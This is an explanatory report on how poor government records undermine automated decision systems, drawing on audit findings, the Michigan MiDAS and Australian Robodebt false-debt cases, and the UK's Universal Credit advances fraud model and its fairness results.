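# AI systems on poor government records: audit findings from defense, health and welfare

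## How AI systems depend on government records

Governments keep records on nearly everyone and everything they deal with, from taxpayers and hospital patients to warehouses and weapons. Officials rely on these records to pay pensions, prescribe drugs and track equipment, and agencies in defense, health and welfare now also run AI on them. "AI" here ranges from simple fixed rules that a computer applies to a case without an official looking at it to statistical models that score people for fraud risk, generative AI that summarizes medical files, and software that carries out multi-step tasks with military data. All of these systems depend, wholly or in part, on what somebody recorded earlier. A program that calculates a benefit uses whatever an employer, a clerk or another agency entered, so a wrong entry can produce a wrong payment even if the program runs as designed.

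Much of the detailed public evidence about these records comes from independent auditors of government. In the United States they include the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the inspectors general inside individual departments. GAO's British counterpart is the National Audit Office (NAO), which reports to Parliament.

### Why the records are poor

Agencies often use data collected for another purpose. British employers send details of the wages they pay to the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, and the Department for Work and Pensions uses the same data to calculate Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. Employers sometimes send a submission twice. As the National Audit Office explained in *Challenges in using data across government* (2019), the tax authority can correct the duplicate later, but the benefits department cannot wait, because the extra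 entry affects what the claimant is due. It therefore checks for duplicates and discards them. This is an interface control, a check that data passing from one system to another arrive complete, accurate and authorized. The department needs it largely because pay data that are good enough for tax are not good enough for calculating benefits.

Manual entry adds errors at the start. A computer can reject a height of 15 cm, but it would accept 165 cm when the clerk meant to type 156.

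Departments also tend to build a new system for each new policy. The NAO counted more than 20 identifiers for people and businesses across ten British government bodies, and it found no common standard for storing a name, a date of birth or an address. Someone who is Sam Jackson in one department's files may be Samantha Jackson in another's. Each department may have its own system of record, the database it treats as the authoritative source for a fact, and nobody has the job of deciding which is right when two disagree. The police, prosecutors, courts, prisons and probation service all organize their data differently, which makes it hard to follow an offender from arrest to release.

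Old software keeps these arrangements in place. In 2019, most of the British government's data sat in legacy systems, which are old IT systems that are out of support, hard to update or hard to connect to others. The health service in England has told hospitals to identify patients by a single NHS number, but many kept using their own numbers because some of their software could not hold that many digits. Modern websites do not necessarily help. In 17 of the government's flagship digital projects, departments largely redesigned the online pages and connected them to the existing system. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, the committee of MPs that scrutinizes public spending, warned that old technology and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk, with 21 of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems still lacking money for repairs. Public Finance's *Legacy systems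 and data issues undermining financial management* (2026) reported a similar NAO warning in June 2026.

A record that was correct when it was made can be wrong a year later, because people move, change jobs, marry and die. After a death in Britain, the family may have to inform the registrar, the pensions department, the tax authority, the driver licensing agency, the passport office, the local council and the family doctor. The Tell Us Once service lets the family notify many of them at once, but they need the various reference numbers to use it. Any office that isn't told keeps treating the dead person as alive.

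Departments told the NAO that cleaning and merging data took 60% to 80% of the time spent on data, and in some areas this was the work of several hundred analysts. The auditors described a culture of tolerating bad data and working around it. This suggests, though the NAO did not put it in these terms, that the staff who work around bad data are also a safeguard, because they know which fields to distrust. An agency that uses AI to automate the task may lose that knowledge if nobody has written it down.

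### What "good data" means

Data quality is the extent to which records are accurate, complete, current, consistent and unique enough for a given use. The British government's standard list of six dimensions comes from the Data Management Association UK, a professional body. The definitions and most of the examples below follow the Government Data Quality Hub's *Meet the data quality dimensions* (2021).

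| Dimension | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The value matches reality | A file gives blue eyes for a person with brown eyes |
| Completeness | Everything that the use requires is present | A patient's file has no entry for allergies |
| Uniqueness | Each person or thing has one record | One patient has two files, and the doctor opens the one without the key test result |
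| Consistency | Values agree within a record and between databases | Two databases give different birth dates for the same person |
| Timeliness | Current data are there when somebody needs them | A hospital's list of free beds is a day old |
| Validity | The value has the right format, type and range | An email address has no @ sign |

Whether data are good enough depends on how they will be used. *What is data quality*, another British government guide, defines good data as data fit for their purpose, which does not require every value to be perfect. A missing email address in a patient's file may do no harm, but a missing allergy could kill the patient. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) applies the same idea with a shorter list, telling American auditors to check accuracy, completeness and whether the data suit the purposes of the audit.

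The six dimensions also differ in how easily an agency can test them. Software can check validity from the database alone, and it can catch many duplicates and contradictions the same way. To check accuracy, somebody has to compare the record with the person. If a record wrongly lists someone's eyes as blue, the value is still valid, and it is consistent with any second database that copied it. A database can therefore pass every automatic test its owners run and still contain inaccurate records.

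### Three routes from a bad record to a bad output

A faulty record can enter an AI system as training data. Predictive models learn from past cases labeled with their recorded outcomes, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". Typing errors scattered across thousands of cases mostly blur the pattern the model learns, but errors that lean one way do more damage. If investigators spent years checking mainly one group of claimants, the fraud they found there was labeled as fraud, while the fraud they never looked for in other groups was labeled "no fraud". The model then partly learns where investigators looked. Correcting a single file does not help, because the agency has to fix the labels and retrain the model. Until it does, the error affects everyone the model scores.

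A record can also be the input for a single decision. A model trained on flawless data may still give the wrong answer for one person because that person's file is wrong. Examples would be a duplicate pay entry that the benefit department's checks fail to catch, or a missing allergy in a file that generative AI summarizes for a doctor. The damage is narrower and, if somebody notices the error, it is simpler to repair by correcting the file and running the case again.

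Data matching, which compares records about the same person or thing in different databases, spreads errors from one agency to another. The clearest example in the NAO's report involved no AI. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave other organizations data on people it considered to be in the country illegally, and those organizations matched the data against their own records to refuse or restrict services. Some of the data were wrong. This became part of the Windrush scandal, in which the government treated long-settled people, many of them from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants. Outside reviewers examined 169 cases in which a financial institution's search of a counter-fraud database had matched a customer to the Home Office list. In 17 of them, or 10%, the person should never have been on the list or should already have been removed. The software had matched the right person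 in those 17 cases, but the Home Office data about them were wrong. The 10% figure covers only the cases reviewed and may not hold for the whole list.

Matching records can also introduce errors. A program that compares names letter by letter will miss that Sam and Samantha Jackson are the same woman, while a looser program may merge the records of two men who share a name and a birthday.

### The arithmetic of linked records

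Suppose a decision needs five facts about a person, each from a different database, and each database is right for 95% of people. Suppose too that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one database makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five facts are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Error rates that look tolerable in one database add up quickly when databases are linked. If five databases are each right about 95% of people and their errors are independent, about 22,600 out of 100,000 people would have at least one wrong fact in their linked file. With ten databases, the share of clean files falls to about 60%. For 95% of files to be clean with five databases, each database would have to be right about 99% of the time. The 95% accuracy rate is an illustration, not a measurement of any real agency, and not every wrong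 fact changes a decision.

Real errors are rarely independent, and correlation changes the share of clean files. If the errors never fall on the same person, 25% of people have one wrong fact each and 75% of files are clean. If they always fall on the same people, 95% are clean. The independent figure of 77% is therefore close to the worst case, and correlated errors usually leave more files clean.

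Errors can be concentrated in a small group of people's records. Suppose a system combines five databases, each right 95% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely for everyone, about 77% of the combined files would be free of errors. If instead each database is right 99% of the time for nine people in ten, but only 59% of the time for the remaining tenth, who perhaps move often or have changed their names, the average for each database is still 95%. About 86% of all files are then free of errors, but only about 7% of the files in that tenth are.

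Correlated errors also cause harm when an agency checks several databases against one another. Suppose five sources each record whether a person is alive, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five will be wrong in only about one case in 860. If four of them copied the first, all five will be wrong together in one case in 20. An official who sees five matching records cannot tell whether they are independent without knowing where each came from.

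### Masking, amplification and exposure

At least three things could happen to these faults as the AI gets better, and the evidence does not show in advance which will dominate.

Masking means that a better model makes faults in the records harder to notice without correcting them. An old program might stop with an error message when a date is missing, but a language model can write a fluent paragraph that hides the gap. A reader who would have noticed a blank may then not think to check for one.

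Amplification means that automation spreads or speeds up the harm that a faulty record can do. A program can repeat overnight, across every similar file, a misreading that would harm one person if a clerk made it. The NAO warned in 2019 that layering new technology such as AI on existing data carried a significant risk of magnifying quality problems, for example where nobody can adequately test the calculations. The auditors had not measured this risk.

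Using a model on government records also exposes their faults. The same NAO report observed that new initiatives often expose poor data. A capable model that reads every page of a file might catch a contradiction that a busy official would miss, but someone still has to correct the system of record.

A single AI project could expose duplicate records, hide gaps and amplify errors that both the model and the staff miss, all at the same time. To separate these effects, researchers need records with known errors, so that they can count the errors people catch with and without the model. Agencies seldom have such records, which is one reason experiments with planted errors are useful.

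### What auditors can and cannot establish

The NAO's head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, certifies the accounts of every government department and has statutory authority to report on whether departments have used resources economically, efficiently and effectively. The Public Accounts Committee then questions officials on the basis of NAO reports. GAO investigates questions from Congress across many agencies, while an inspector general examines one department in depth. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) lists the material behind health inspections by the inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which includes interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations. That office now reviews this material with Copilot Chat, an AI assistant. Some auditors also publish readiness criteria, the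 conditions that an agency's data, controls and staff should meet before it deploys an AI system.

Auditors depend on the agencies they audit for access, so an audit that reports no problem may reflect how little the auditors could see. In 2026 GAO tried to establish which systems six agencies had opened to teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative President Trump set up in January 2025. GAO's *DOGE Data Protection* (2026) states that four agencies gave partial information and that two, VA and the Small Business Administration, did not answer its requests about system access. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies also challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO could not determine how far the teams' access went.

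Even when auditors have full access, their findings support some conclusions better than others. Auditors at every level of American government follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). GAO's *Requirements* oblige them to gather enough evidence, of good enough quality, to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training guide for government staff, breaks a traditional finding into criteria (what should be the case), condition (what is the case), effect, cause and recommendation. Audits can be very strong on the condition, because reviewers can, for example, pull 169 cases and count 17 that are wrong. The cause is the auditor's explanation for the gap between condition and criteria, and it usually rests on interviews, documents and judgment.

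To test whether bad records cause wrong benefit decisions, a researcher could randomly assign claims to two groups, clean the records in one, and compare the decisions. Random assignment would spread other influences, such as staff shortages or an unusually strict office, about evenly between the groups, so a difference in outcomes would point to the records. Auditors, by contrast, arrive after the event and see only what happened. In a 2012 guide to designing evaluations, GAO conceded that its own staff can seldom if ever run a true experiment, because the agency running a program controls who enters it. GAO added that case studies mostly generate hypotheses, though it allowed for the close study of a single critical event, such as a fatal accident.

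Audits can still provide evidence about cause. In a separate report on randomized experiments, GAO argued that accepting only such experiments as proof would exclude many worthwhile practices, and that the credibility of other methods depends on how well they rule out competing explanations. How well an auditor can do that varies with the technology. If a fixed rule turns an income figure into a debt, the auditor can repeat the calculation, and getting the same wrong answer nearly settles the cause. If a statistical model weighs dozens of fields, the auditor can show that one field was wrong, but has to rerun the model on a corrected record to find out whether the error changed the score.

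## Averaged incomes and false debts in Michigan and Australia

During the 2010s, Michigan and Australia used fixed rules to turn income records into debts, and demanded money that many people did not owe. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, sought repayment of supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Neither used a model that learned from past cases. MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* in December 2020. Anyone with the same inputs can rerun the arithmetic, so the two schemes make a good baseline for judging more capable systems.

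### From a wage report to a fraud bill

In October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced its roughly 30-year-old mainframe with MiDAS, a $47 million system. According to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

MiDAS matched what claimants had told the agency against records from employers, other state agencies and the federal government, going back as far as six years. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the early steps of this process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling in a suit by five people whom the state had accused of fraud. The judges took the facts from the complaint, as courts do at that stage, and some details later changed. For example, the complaint alleged that the agency never emailed claimants about their questionnaires,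 but evidence in the later district court case showed that it had emailed some of them.

When an employer's record and a claimant's disagreed, MiDAS flagged the claimant without checking whether the employer had made the mistake. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to the claimant's online account. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Another was why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits, with answers such as "I needed the money". Claimants could not tell from the form what the discrepancy was, and they had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.

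MiDAS then applied chains of if-then rules that the agency called logic trees. If no reply arrived in time, it classed the case as intentional fraud. Certain answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant had also denied lying on purpose. The program could not assess intent. Agency staff sometimes made the decision instead, but they followed the same logic trees. The program moved the case of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, from "pending" to "closed" within several seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

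Claimants then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. The agency had posted the questionnaire in 2014, after she stopped claiming in 2013, and she admitted that she had been deleting its emails.

A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. It collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk this way between 2014 and 2016, while the post office was returning its letters to her as undeliverable.

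### The averaging rule

Employers in Michigan reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on weekly earnings. The agency estimated those earnings with a rule it called income spreading, which divided the quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended the rule for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. But according to the complaint, MiDAS used it to decide whom to flag.

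Suppose a woman is out of work for the first seven weeks of a quarter. She claims benefits and truthfully reports that she has earned nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $6,500 in the last six weeks, or about $1,083 a week. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which is correct. The rule gives

$6,500 ÷ 13 = $500 a week.

MiDAS would compare that $500 with each of her seven reports of zero, and all seven honest claims would look false. The average gives the right total for the quarter but the wrong figure for every week, $500 too high in the first seven and about $583 too low in the last six. If the state had paid her $300 a week and demanded it all back, she would owe $2,100 plus a 400% penalty of $8,400.

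A man might work all 13 weeks at $500 a week, but claim benefits for the first seven and hide his wages. His employer would also report $6,500, so the agency would have the same quarterly total and the same seven weekly reports of zero income for him as for the woman who reported honestly.

Quarterly totals can still expose some false claims. If someone claims in every week of the quarter and reports lower total earnings than the employer does, either the claimant or the employer has made an error. If someone claims in 12 weeks, reports no earnings and would have to have earned $6,500 in the one remaining week, the agency has good reason to telephone the employer. In most other cases, the person could have earned the wages in weeks when they were not claiming.

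The case of Khadija Cole, one of the five plaintiffs, appears to be a real example of income spreading. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks of 2014. It demanded the $362 it had paid her for each week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. The judge accepted the identical weekly figures as evidence of income spreading, though a salaried worker might well earn the same amount every week. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case does not establish that she was innocent.

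### How many accusations were wrong

MiDAS marked 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, when the agency stopped using it to decide fraud cases. In 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor reviewed 22,427 of these cases and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% error rate in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and much later coverage comes from this review. Some accounts, including the Sixth Circuit's 2019 opinion, attribute the review to Michigan's Auditor General. The Auditor General had separately found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld and that many of the accused had never received a notice, as Michigan Public (2016) had reported months earlier.

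A wider review followed in 2017, covering 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone, 2016 review | 22,427 | 93% |
| MiDAS alone, 2017 review | 40,195 | 85% |
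| MiDAS, then an investigator, 2017 review | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% figure is the better estimate for the automated decisions because it covers far more of them. In both reviews the agency was judging its own work, which gave it a motive to understate the errors, although new managers had taken over by 2017. The agency reversed 43,928 findings in the second review and promised refunds of $20.8 million. The fund that received the penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

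The 93% is the share of cases in which the agency found no fraud, though many of those people had still received money they were not due. According to the agency, in most of the 2017 reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. American accounting rules would call these improper payments, a category that includes honest mistakes. In the remaining reversals, the employer's quarterly wages had not been earned in the weeks the person claimed for, which is the averaging problem. If the agency's account is right, averaging explains only a minority of Michigan's false accusations.

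Nobody has a firm count of how many people the penalties bankrupted. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) puts the number at more than a thousand, and Gilman cites both that figure and another above 11,000. She also reports that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

### What the courts decided

The Michigan Legislature's *MI HB4982* (2016) required more notice and examination before a finding of fraud, and the agency could no longer base one solely on a computer-detected mismatch. A 2017 settlement required the state to suspend collections under the automated system and review the findings.

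Claims for damages took longer. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the five plaintiffs pursue claims that agency officials had denied them due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the state takes property, but rejected their equal protection and Fourth Amendment claims. In March 2021, in a further ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the forms gave claimants inadequate notice that they were accused of fraud. It refused to dismiss the case against CSG and FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS, and described income spreading as "falsified evidence".

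In June 2023 a divided Sixth Circuit panel sharply criticized the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). The two contractors settled for $120,000 and $60,000.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 and took his tax refund even though he had protested in time. It later agreed that he had been eligible all along and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people in his position could sue the state for damages under the Michigan constitution. The case ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024.

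### Robodebt

Australia made the same kind of calculation with even coarser data. Its tax office held one annual income figure per person, while welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services spread the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what recipients had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so someone disputing a debt in 2016 could need six-year-old payslips.

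Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, criticised the method in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. It assumed that people on benefits had steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for anyone with irregular work. It worked especially badly for students because the Australian tax year does not match the academic year. For example, a student might earn $26,000 over 13 fortnights of full-time work, then claim a student payment for the other 13 while earning nothing. Averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the student's 13 accurate reports of zero income look false.

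In August 2022, the Australian government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to summon witnesses. Led by Catherine Holmes, it heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. In a summary, the commission wrote that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

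Australia's robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese said the scheme had more than 500,000 victims and quoted the commission's finding that it was "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

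Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly rejected averaged debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department carried on until November 2019 despite these warnings. Each successful appeal cleared one person but left the rule in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. Its other 56 recommendations include getting legal advice on the data exchanges with the tax office and publishing the rules behind automated decisions. The Commission did not recommend that the tax office make its income records more accurate.

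### Three causes

That omission makes sense, because in most cases the tax office's figures were not the problem. An annual total could be accurate, complete and consistent and still not show what a person earned in a given fortnight. British pay data that are good enough for tax but not for Universal Credit have a similar weakness. Cleaning the data would not have helped, so the agencies needed either more detailed data or a different use for the data they had.

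With weekly wage figures, the agency would not have needed to average, and it would have cleared the woman with the $6,500. It would still have accused most of the others. If someone had reported take-home pay instead of gross pay, the weekly data would also show a real discrepancy, and the agency would still have to find out whether the misreporting was deliberate.

Averaging was a bad way to estimate weekly pay, but in Michigan the rule that treated a failure to reply as fraud probably did more harm, since it turned honest overpayments into offenses with a 400% penalty. By the agency's account, the overpayments were usually real and the accusations of fraud were false. The agency could have kept the quarterly data and used a mismatch as a reason to ask questions. Australia's Robodebt relied much more on averaging, which often produced debts that people did not owe.

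The effect of removing people is harder to measure. Reversals fell from 85% to 44% when an investigator took part, which suggests that staff caught many errors. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of case they received. A 44% reversal rate is still high, and one likely reason is that staff were following the same logic trees as the computer, so they had to apply the rules that caused the errors.

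An agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees, and the director switched off automatic decisions after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. CSG had recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the tender CSG helped write called for software that could decide cases "without staff intervention".

Besides the three causes above, Michigan also had bad records. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, reported that some records did not transfer from the old mainframe and that others could no longer be reproduced even in the old system. Robert Kester had truthfully reported quitting his job in August 2013, weeks before MiDAS started. The state accused him of fraud anyway, and a judge who threw out the case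 in April 2014 blamed a glitch in the new system. The investigation could not establish which records the transfer had damaged, and the agency would not confirm that there had been a problem.

### What a better model would have changed

If Michigan had run a current language model on the same files, it would have fixed some errors. Nathan Gazza faxed the agency a form, which was stored with scanned documents that MiDAS could not read, and a judge later reversed the fraud finding against him. Today's models read scanned forms easily. They could also have read explanations in claimants' own words, so the agency would have had less reason to limit everyone to multiple-choice answers.

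A model or a person reading whole files could also have caught contradictions just by comparing entries. In Michelle Davison's case, the agency sent her questionnaire to an address in Flint where, she testified, she no longer lived. A later notice to the same address came back as undeliverable, and in December 2014 she telephoned to give her new address. The agency never sent the questionnaire again, and within three weeks it issued a new fraud finding.

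No model could have recovered the weekly earnings, because the quarterly total does not contain them, nor could a model have recovered source documents that the agency had lost. From a person's occupation and work history, a good model might estimate that she probably earned her $6,500 after she stopped claiming. The agency could sensibly use such estimates to choose whom to call, but each would still be a guess about one individual, which a phone call to the employer would settle.

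As a rough calculation, if 7% of 50,000 flagged people committed fraud, in line with the first review, 3,500 would be guilty and 46,500 innocent. A model that classified both groups correctly 90% of the time, which is generous given the data, would accuse 3,150 of the guilty and 4,650 of the innocent. It would make 90% fewer false accusations than accusing everyone, but about 60% of the people it accused would still be innocent.

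Training a machine-learning fraud score would also have been difficult, because at least 20,965 of the agency's "fraud" labels were wrong. Many of them recorded only that a person had failed to answer a questionnaire, so a model that fitted those labels well would have predicted non-response rather than fraud.

Better models could also have hidden the averaging. Pay of exactly $733.45 for 13 weeks in a row looks suspicious, and a lawyer can divide the quarterly total by 13 to see where it came from. A model that filled in a realistic pattern of busy and slack weeks would be closer to the truth on average, but its figures would look like real payroll data, so a claimant would find it harder to show that nobody had recorded them. This masking would be a risk even if the model's estimates were much better than the flat average. An agency could reduce the risk by labeling every estimated figure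 as an estimate.

In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Michigan that every fraud finding first needed a full investigation and a chance for the claimant to rebut it, and that an automated system could not make the decision. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department's objection to automated decisions would have applied even to a program that made no errors.

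## Fraud scoring in the UK's Universal Credit

The rules used in Michigan and Australia were simple enough to check with a calculator. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) instead looks for fraud in Universal Credit with a machine-learning model that learned its rules from past cases. The model flags requests for money that look risky, and a caseworker decides whether to pay.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its spending on benefits, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Fraud made up £6.5 billion of this, claimants' mistakes £1.9 billion and officials' mistakes £1.0 billion. Two-thirds of the total was in Universal Credit. DWP gets these figures by checking a random sample of claims, so they include fraud that nobody had suspected.

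### From a request to a caseworker

People who claim Universal Credit have to wait for their first payment, but they can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive. The online service for advances was an early target for fraud. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites an NAO estimate of about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the service's first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

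DWP used to make every claimant attend an appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying an advance. Since May 2022 it has used a model, alongside other fraud controls, to choose whom to check. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that DWP trained the model on historical claims and fraud referrals. DWP's transparency record for the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, calls it a supervised binary classifier, which means it learned from labeled cases and sorts requests into two groups, high risk of fraud or not.

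When someone requests an advance, the Universal Credit system sends the details of their claim to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is above a set threshold, DWP holds the payment and refers the request to a caseworker. The caseworker reviews all the relevant information, for which the claimant may have to provide more evidence, and then pays or refuses. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

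Caseworkers do not see the score, and DWP does not tell them that a model made the referral. DWP also sends them some requests that the model rated low risk. This is a better safeguard than telling staff to ignore the model, because they cannot defer to a score they have never seen. But a claimant whose advance is late cannot learn from the caseworker that a model was involved.

### What the model learns from

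The label for a past request comes from its outcome. DWP's fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flagged request as a correct referral if the caseworker refused to pay. A refusal is one official's judgment on the available evidence, well short of a conviction. Some of those refused may have been honest claimants who could not produce the right documents, and DWP does not count them separately. Its national statistics also use a loose standard. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), DWP records an overpayment as fraud when the claimant's information was wrong or incomplete and there is a suspicion of intent.

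Requests that nobody reviews are a harder problem. If DWP pays an advance without checking the request, it doesn't find out whether the request was honest unless something later reveals it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases are labelled honest or fraudulent.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 requests each contain 2% fraud. Staff check 2,000 requests from group A and 500 from group B, chosen at random within each group, and find 40 frauds in A and 10 in B. If DWP labels every unchecked request as honest, group A appears to have four times as much fraud as group B, though the true rates are the same.

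DWP could instead train the model only on the checked requests. That works in this example, where staff found fraud in 2% of checked requests from both groups (40 of 2,000 in A and 10 of 500 in B), but only because the checks were random. If staff had chosen the 500 requests from group B because they looked suspicious, they might have found 30 frauds. The fraud rate among checked requests would then be 6% in B and 2% in A, and the model would learn that group B is three times as risky.

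The remedy is to check some requests at random, regardless of the model's score. DWP does this on a limited scale by sending a random sample of low-risk requests to caseworkers, partly to monitor the frauds that the model misses. However, random checks take a lot of staff time. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, staff would have to review about 10,000 random requests to find 200 frauds, and frauds would be even rarer among requests that the model rates as low risk. DWP withheld its description of the training data from the transparency record, so outsiders cannot tell how much the random sample contributes to that data or how DWP labels requests that nobody checked.

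DWP retrains the model on the results of reviews, which helps correct false alarms much more than missed fraud. If the model flags too many honest people in one group, caseworkers approve most of their requests, and retraining should lower the group's scores. But when the model overlooks a type of fraud, caseworkers see it only in the small random sample, so there are few labels to learn from.

### Why most flags can be wrong

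Even a fairly good model will flag more honest people than fraudsters if fraud is rare. Take 100,000 requests, of which 2%, or 2,000, are fraudulent. The model catches 60% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest requests:

- 60% of 2,000 = 1,200 true flags
- 5% of 98,000 = 4,900 false flags

Caseworkers would receive 6,100 requests, of which 1,200 (about 20%) would be fraudulent. The model would miss another 800 frauds.

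Catching more fraud would not do much to increase the share of flags that are correct. If the model caught 90% of the frauds and still flagged 5% of honest requests, 27% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 60% but flagged only 1% of honest requests, 55% would be correct. Faulty records can easily raise the false-flag rate. For example, if they raised it from 5% to 6%, another 980 honest people would have their money held up, with no additional fraud found.

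The flags also become less reliable as fraud becomes rarer. With the same model and a fraud rate of 0.5%, there would be 300 true flags and 4,975 false ones, so only about one in 18 would be right. A department that reduces fraud by other means should expect a larger share of its model's flags to be wrong, even if the model has not changed.

DWP found its model 2.9 times more effective than random selection in 2024–25. The department compared the share of flagged requests that caseworkers refused with the share they refused in a control sample, which combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably this means that DWP drew the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results to the same effect, so that the sample represents requests as a whole. If the sample held equal numbers of each, half of it would be flagged requests, and the model could not score above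 2.

The imaginary model above is about 10 times better than random selection, since 20% of its flags are right and only 2% of all requests are fraudulent. If fraud really were 2% of requests, a model 2.9 times better than random would be right about 6% of the time, or once in 17 flags. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 were between £0 and £60 million. The top of that range is 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid out, and at that rate about 22% of flags would be right. These figures are rough because the range measures money rather than requests and includes honest mistakes. DWP's assessment contains only ratios, not the share of flags that were right, and the department withheld the scale of the model's use from the transparency record. DWP's model is clearly better than random selection, but the published evidence is consistent with a share of correct flags anywhere from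 very low to about one in five.

### Older claimants, foreign nationals and couples

UKAuthority reported that DWP was running weekly fairness checks because of some evidence of bias involving older claimants. DWP analyzed the model's fairness in early 2024 but did not publish the results, arguing that publication would make the model less effective against fraud. Its annual report stated that the results raised no "immediate concerns". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an internal analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee pressed for disclosure, and DWP published its first detailed assessment in July 2025.

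For each group, DWP calculated how often the model referred requests and how often a caseworker then refused the referred requests. Both figures in the table are ratios to a comparison group, which has a value of 1.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
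| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
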